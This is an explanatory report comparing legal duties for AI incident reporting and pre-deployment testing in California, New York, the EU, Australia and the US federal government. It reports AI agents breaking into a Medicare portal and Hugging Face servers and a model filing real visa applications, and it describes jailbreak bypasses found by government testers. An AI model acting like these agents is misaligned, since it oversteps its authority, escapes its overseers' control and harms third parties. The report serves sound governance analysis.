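# Mandatory versus voluntary participation in AI incident reporting and pre-deployment testing

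## What do voluntary and mandatory participation mean here?

AI incident reporting means telling a government body or other companies about events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a new model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release, here mainly by a government body or another outsider. A company may do either voluntarily, or a law may require it to. Whether mandatory participation gives better results than voluntary participation depends a good deal on what the company is free to refuse.

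On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) that had been assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had written the incident up internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI seems to have been free to choose both the date and the address. The government responded with a plan to make rapid notice compulsory, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

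From 1 January 2027, New York will require frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

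OpenAI's staff had the incident on file by 12 August at the latest, and the company's email came 29 days after that. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August. But such a deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, so it would not have covered the 54 days between the Medicare break-in and 12 August, during which OpenAI may not have known about it. The break-in also might not have met New York's definition of an incident, which mostly covers death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe.

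### What an incident report contains

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Definitions vary among researchers and from law to law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, base their definitions on harm that has actually happened.

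New York's form is short. It requires the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved use of a model inside the company. Other templates require more detail. Sidhu and colleagues compared those of the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and found that all of them broadly cover when the incident began and ended, which system was involved, what caused it, and what harm followed. The Commission asks for product identifiers and software versions, while the OECD puts more emphasis on how the system was being used and how much it did on its own.

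Reporting schemes also differ in how much they expect a reporter to know at the start. The Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD and CSET forms are designed to capture causes in detail from the outset. New York also favors a quick initial report, and lets developers amend it when they learn more.

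OpenAI's email shows why a first report is rarely enough. In it, OpenAI described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, which files the model had read, and the small test file it had created. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Yet the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The date was also unsettled, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave it as 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do.

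### What a pre-deployment test involves

In a pre-deployment test, the developer lets evaluators use the model before customers can, and the version they get matters a great deal. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, so an evaluator who saw only a public version would have examined a rather different system. Commercial secrecy also complicates access. Piper Alderman says the Australian plan leaves open how to reconcile meaningful outside scrutiny with companies' concerns about proprietary models.

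Evaluators then test the model on tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability, such as providing expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. They may also try to break its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Interpreting the results requires a standard, usually a threshold set beforehand that specifies how much protection a model needs if it reaches a given level of capability.

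The evaluators then give their findings to the developer and, in some arrangements, to a government. The developer may strengthen the safeguards and ask for another round of testing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which also contains the 72-hour rule, requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. The summary must cover the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

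The last step is deciding whether to release the model. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they review test results before they deploy a model, but it leaves the decision to the company. An outside evaluator may find a serious problem and have no power to stop the release.

### Degrees of compulsion

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems into voluntary ones and ones that are mandatory by law. For many purposes that is enough, but it hides several arrangements in between. From the weakest to the strongest:

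1. *A free choice.* The developer may report or stay silent, and may submit a model for testing or keep it to itself. OpenAI's email to Services Australia looks like a case of this. So are the tests of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines models with the developers' consent.
2. *A promise that binds once made.* The RAISE Act makes large developers write and publish a safety framework, but leaves them much of its content. Suppose a company writes that outside evaluators will see every major model before release, and then skips one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A pledge in a press release, with no such clause behind it, sits much closer to a free choice.
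3. *A condition for a benefit.* White House memoranda of 2024, which Wei and Heim cite, required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. A company that disliked the condition could do without the contract. How free that choice is depends on the size of the contract.
4. *A statutory duty to report or test.* New York's 72-hour rule is a duty to report. Australia has proposed a duty of the other kind, under which frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, though the government has yet to publish draft legislation. A company that breaks a duty like this faces a penalty, but its model does not automatically leave the market.
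5. *A permit.* Release is unlawful until an authority has agreed to it, as with new medicines in most countries. For AI this would mean that a regulator looks at the test results and says yes or no.

The RAISE Act requires large developers to register, but no official has to be satisfied that their models are safe, as a permit would require. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons.

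An arrangement is voluntary, in the ordinary sense, if a developer can decline or leave it without legal penalty. The free choice and the condition for a benefit are therefore both voluntary, even if the developer loses a lot by refusing. The binding promise is voluntary when the company makes it and mandatory afterwards, though New York complicates this by requiring a framework in the first place. The duty and the permit are mandatory throughout.

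One law can also compel the two activities to different degrees. The RAISE Act sets a deadline, measured in hours, for incident reports. For outside testing, it requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which seems to leave open how much testing they do and on which models. Calling the Act "mandatory" without saying what it mandates would be misleading.

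### Who gains from a report, and who from a test

An incident report benefits others more than its author. OpenAI already knew what its agent had done by the time it wrote to Canberra. If other developers heard that an agent had failed to get data from one health body and then broken into another's server, they could check whether their own agents do the same. Other agencies could check their own portals for the same vulnerability. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because everyone receives it, whether or not they helped provide it. A developer can therefore free-ride by studying its rivals' reports and filing none of its own.

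The Medicare case also shows an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. Services Australia took the portal offline and had analysts working on the problem overnight. The government moved the data to more secure systems and ran a review across several agencies. Australian taxpayers presumably paid for most of this. The basic economic case for mandatory participation is that a company that counts only its own costs will tend to spend too little on preventing such events and on telling others about them.

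The case assumes, however, that a report reaches someone who can use it. A confidential report is a smaller public good than an open one, even when the law requires it. In New York, incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office that receives them may share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Rival developers may therefore learn little from a given incident, and perhaps learn it a year late. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses also carries risks, which is one reason to keep reports confidential.

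Testing differs from reporting because the developer may learn something from it. If evaluators find that a model's safeguards fail, the company can repair them before a customer or a criminal finds the same weakness. A safer model also benefits outsiders, but the developer keeps part of the gain. This benefit suggests that developers would need less pressure to test than to report.

Companies also have reasons to avoid both reporting and testing. A report takes some staff time and then exposes the company to blame. Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, which gives companies a reason to be less candid. A test takes time before release, when time is most valuable, and a bad result can delay a product while a competitor launches. Reluctant companies are therefore likely to withhold incident reports or write them vaguely, but to limit testing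 by giving evaluators too little access or too few days.

Testing and incident reporting cannot replace each other. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, tests check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use brings failures that nobody thought of. Reports can catch those, but only if someone notices them. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Under a reporting duty, a company can be punished for hiding what it knows, but the duty is much less effective at exposing problems the company never looked for.

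### What there is to compare

Whether a mandatory arrangement is better than a voluntary one depends on how many developers take part, how good the resulting information is, and how much enforcement costs. An arrangement that does better on one of these measures may not do better on the others.

Participation is the easiest to count, but the number of participants can mislead. In its findings for the RAISE Act, New York's legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. It objected that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, which is as much about quality as about numbers. The share of incidents that authorities learn about also matters. Even if every developer in a country had a duty to report, the authorities might hear of very few incidents if the definition of an incident were narrow.

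Good information is prompt, accurate and detailed enough for someone else to act on. Making participation mandatory can clearly help with promptness, but its effect on detail is less certain. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems tend to serve either learning or accountability, but rarely both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to come forward. If the law required them to report, the same fear would probably lead them to file reports that were on time and cleared by lawyers but short on detail.

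Enforcement cost covers everything spent or lost in making a duty effective: monitoring, paperwork, penalties and delay. Some of it is visible. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its RAISE Act, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. Other burdens, such as delayed releases and a shortage of qualified people, don't appear in any public budget. When Australia announced its plan for independent evaluation, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan included the people to do the work, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. If there are too few of them, a duty to test could leave developers waiting for evaluations.

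## Which AI incidents must developers report by law?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report some AI incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The United States has no general federal statute on AI incident reporting. Most of the existing duties apply only when someone has died or been injured, or when the damage is very large. A developer may therefore not have to report that its agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not reach the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

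The main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incident", in four clauses | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
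| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same four clauses | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, with the same revenue limit | Starts 1 January 2027 |
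| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive cases | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Set by member states | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
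| Super Intelligence Force statement | AI companies in the US | Incidents involving their models | Prompt disclosure | Not specified | None named | Issued October 2026, with no statute behind it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers that train and evaluate advanced agents | Control incident or near miss | None binding | The three agencies | None | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four triggers, three of which need no harm | 72 hours | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill in the House |

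### SB 53, clause by clause

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since the start of 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and an event has to meet only one of them.

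The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets in training and that anyone needs to run the model. Accessing, changing or copying the weights without permission counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has nothing to report under this clause. A single injury would make the theft reportable, but it may come months after the theft, when a warning to other developers would be much less useful.

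The second clause is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
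- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Property damage can satisfy this clause without any death or injury, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. It is less clear how much harm must actually occur. The natural reading seems to be that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the losses pass one of the two thresholds. A looser reading would accept smaller harm from an event that could have become that bad. A company deciding whether it must report will presumably prefer the first reading.

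Developers must also report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but SB 53 does not define loss of control. An agent that leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's server has arguably escaped control, but the developer does not have to report it under this clause unless someone is injured or killed as a result.

Only the last clause can reach an event before any harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Three limits narrow it:

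- The deception must be aimed at the developer. An agent that tricks an outside website does not qualify, however much damage it might do there.
- It must occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". Deception during an ordinary coding test, or in training, could still count.
- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not risen enough, the state may never hear of the event.

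The break-in at the Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent would probably not have met any of the four clauses. Nobody seems to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The incident would have qualified only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that indicated a greater risk of catastrophe.

The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it looks. It covers an imminent danger to someone's life or health only if the danger comes from a critical safety incident, so the event must first meet one of the four definitions. Stolen weights or a loss of control meet those definitions only if someone has already been hurt. The rule can speed up a warning that more people are in danger, but it would normally require a warning before anyone is hurt only if the incident involves a deceptive model.

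SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, slightly wider definition of an incident. Under it, theft of model weights counts if it leads to property damage, and the model need not be above the 10²⁶ threshold. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, so the wider definition helps determine who is protected, but it does not add to what their employer must report.

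Every frontier developer must report, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones, defined by the same $500 million revenue test as in New York. A well-funded startup with a very capable model and few customers would have to report incidents but would face no fine under the Act if it didn't.

Even when no incident has occurred, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential, as it does incident reports. From 1 January 2027 it must publish anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed, a year before New York has to.

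### New York's shorter deadline

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four clauses word for word. New York therefore requires developers to report the same few events as California does, but sooner, within 72 hours. If California officials were right about the Hugging Face breach, New York's law would not have required a report of it either.

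The reporting period also begins differently in the two states. Suppose that on 1 March engineers find logs that make it reasonable to believe their model escaped control and injured someone, and an internal investigation confirms this on 15 March. In New York, the 72 hours run from 1 March, so the report is due on 4 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report could be due on 16 March or 30 March, depending on which date counts as the discovery. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

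The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services may pass incident reports to the attorney general, the official who can sue. The department can also write further rules, including requirements for information after an incident, so the short form that developers fill in at first may grow without a new statute.

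The duty to file a disclosure statement also starts on 1 January 2027, because the New York State Senate lists the whole article as taking effect then. A large developer that has not filed can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is much smaller than the penalty for failing to report an incident.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

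The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list, since it can cover serious property damage well below $1 billion and discrimination by an AI system that injures nobody. Near misses don't qualify, because one of the listed outcomes must have occurred.

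The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers may sign to show that they comply, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for an initial report. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to outside systems, so a signatory may have to report within five days an event that California requires developers to report only if someone was injured. The signatory then sends updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

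Signing is optional, and Meta declined. A provider that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55 and loses only the certainty about what "undue delay" means. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A large fine gives a company more reason to report, but it may also make its lawyers more likely to argue that no reportable incident occurred.

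Article 73 instead covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control safety equipment. They must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They usually have up to 15 days after becoming aware of it, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 73 relies on that category, so it presumably has little practical effect until those dates. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, which matters more for frontier developers.

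Even where the EU's reporting duty applies, the main result is a document written by the company. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of incidents.

Australia may soon add its own reporting duty. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed the Medicare break-in, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a story from The Guardian. One recommendation is to consider requiring notification, within set periods, of model misbehaviour and of cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. The government has thus agreed to consider a duty but has not yet proposed one in detail. The review also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures against harm.

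### The federal position in the United States

CNA, the Singaporean news channel, reported in September 2026 that no single US federal law is aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no broad rule requires them to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. It listed the general laws that may apply instead. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. That rule would cover Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in October, once it is listed. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads the public about the safety of its products.

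These laws protect investors, people whose data has leaked, and consumers. A developer that finds in testing that its model evades oversight may have no clear federal obligation to tell anyone if nobody outside the company has yet been harmed.

In early October, the White House spoke as if the law required developers to report incidents. On 4 October, President Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force said that companies must promptly disclose incidents involving their models and that it would not tolerate late reports. It also said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional", and called this a critical national security duty. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted real visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions*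 (Gold, 2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the task force's first action. Axios observed that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

The statement is best read as a strong demand. A company that ignored it might lose the administration's goodwill or be investigated under another law, but nobody has pointed to a statute it would break by staying silent. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications on 17 October as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

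The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) puts the start of the task force's work in mid-October. If the 120 days run from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027.

#### What the federal practices ask for

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The three were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency). Hoefer (2026) describes the practices' two central definitions in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

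A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an adversary directs the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page it reads, the event is not primarily a control incident, because the agent did not compromise the safeguards on its own initiative.

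A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the practices, developers are also asked to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before the system resumes operation.

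In most respects these definitions cover far more than the state laws do. Stolen weights are an exception, because theft by outsiders is an ordinary cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident. The visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer says, and so does the Medicare break-in, but neither seems to meet California's or New York's definition. A near miss would almost never meet it. Companies must by law report the rarest and worst events, but the government relies on their goodwill to report the common ones, which are often more instructive.

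Voluntary federal guidance could become binding under state law for developers that choose to follow it. California and New York both allow the responsible state office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rule. Guidance qualifies only if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. If a developer then declares that it will follow the designated document, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law. New York would also require copies of the reports.

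#### The process assigned to Emil Michael

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. On 12 November he told a White House meeting about his work with AI companies on reporting protocols. That account comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relays Bloomberg's story in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The government does not seem to have published a finished protocol since.

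At the same meeting, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, perhaps longer, so that companies would report serious ones. This suggests that the administration had begun to rely on incentives. The officials argued that agencies' standards for deciding when to act against a company may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. They were in effect recommending a safe harbour, which would spare companies some of the consequences of incidents they report. This protection would depend on agencies adopting it, and a federal agency's restraint would not by itself stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from taking action.

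By early December, the task force had also met developers about the voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent oversight committee was to meet by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern audits and internal controls, not compulsory incident reports.

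### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, would close much of the gap between the state definitions and the federal practices. Like the state laws, it would apply to anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue, and like New York it would allow 72 hours to report. Unlike the state laws, it would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if no one was killed or injured. They would also have to report a model that deceived them, except in a test meant to elicit deception. An agent that broke out of its test environment would arguably count as a loss of control, although the bill would be clearer if it defined the phrase.

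Developers would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, through a confidential channel that members of the public could also use. The bill requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, though later regulations could require more. The under secretary would have no power to subpoena documents or otherwise investigate, and would depend on the developer to volunteer further details. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An ordinary incident report would not oblige the secretary to act.

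In exchange, the bill would prevent states from regulating frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, it would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would have one deadline for reporting incidents instead of several, and the public would benefit from a wider definition of an incident. However, the bill does not make the displacement of state law depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down those duties, the state laws might remain displaced with nothing to replace them.

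Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has also been before Congress. In September, CNA described a bill, possibly the same one, that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Companies would have to report well before anyone was injured, whereas most of California's definition applies only once an injury has occurred.

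None of these bills seems to have advanced since the November elections, and any that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of possible supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he calls the evidence less clear than for some other measures. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House.

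## Who must submit an AI model for testing before release?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or Britain requires developers to give the government new models for testing before release, so developers there submit them by agreement. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and companies that sign its code of practice must usually also use outside evaluators. China comes closest to requiring permission, because a company there must assess a chatbot and complete a filing with the authorities before it can legally offer the chatbot to the public.

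"Mandatory testing" can mean that a developer must run tests itself, let an outsider run them, or wait for approval before release. A developer could meet the first requirement without giving any outsider access to the model.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The US government tests models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had been taking part since 2024 and continued under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counts these five developers as every major American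 frontier lab, although Meta was not among them.

Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and CAISI can run them in classified settings. The center also looks for weaknesses in the safeguards. SecureWorld reports that in CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, testers could get past the model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched these weaknesses.

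By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is probably lower.

CAISI has no power to block a release. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" and help the government better understand what models can do. The center also has no permanent legal status, so a future administration could close it without congressional approval.

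CAISI's position has weakened since May. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Developers may still get useful findings from CAISI, but the public has little way of knowing what they are.

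### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June, President Trump ordered officials to design a second voluntary route, centred on cybersecurity. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to develop a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

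The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those trusted partners. The text of the order therefore sets an earlier date than news reports, which often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer planning to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October would give the government access from 1 September at the earliest, and the public might not get the model until after 1 October. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

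The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It provides for access and for the choice of partners, but states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities so, read literally, it would exclude a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

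The government finished the framework but has not published it. In early August, a White House official said it was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Nobody seems to have reported its release since.

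Outsiders know of the arrangement only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, which officials from several agencies would share, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log every access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the public release rather than early ones, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them.

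Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to catch danger before release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. With a closed model, the developer can still withdraw it or change its safeguards after launch. The exclusion makes more sense as a political commitment to leave open models alone.

### The June export-control directive

The same month, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a testing law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for particular items. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three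 weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security before they returned to customers.

Anthropic offers its models online to customers in many countries, and US export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An export rule does not, on its face, stop a company from selling to Americans, but Anthropic presumably could not separate permitted users from forbidden ones quickly enough to keep the service running.

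The government compelled Anthropic to act though there was no standing rule on testing. Anthropic had no advance notice of which tests its models had to pass, how long a review might take, or what would end it. The letter placed no obligations on other developers. The executive order did not prevent the government from doing this, because its refusal of licensing limits only what officials may do under that section of the order and does not change the government's powers under export law.

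The episode probably changed what "voluntary" means to developers. Conner calls the new framework a de facto licensing system. A company may still decline a review without legal penalty, but it has now seen a rival lose its best products for three weeks because of a letter. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. Both companies already had agreements with CAISI, so the letter may have had little to do with their cooperation.

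### The White House accord

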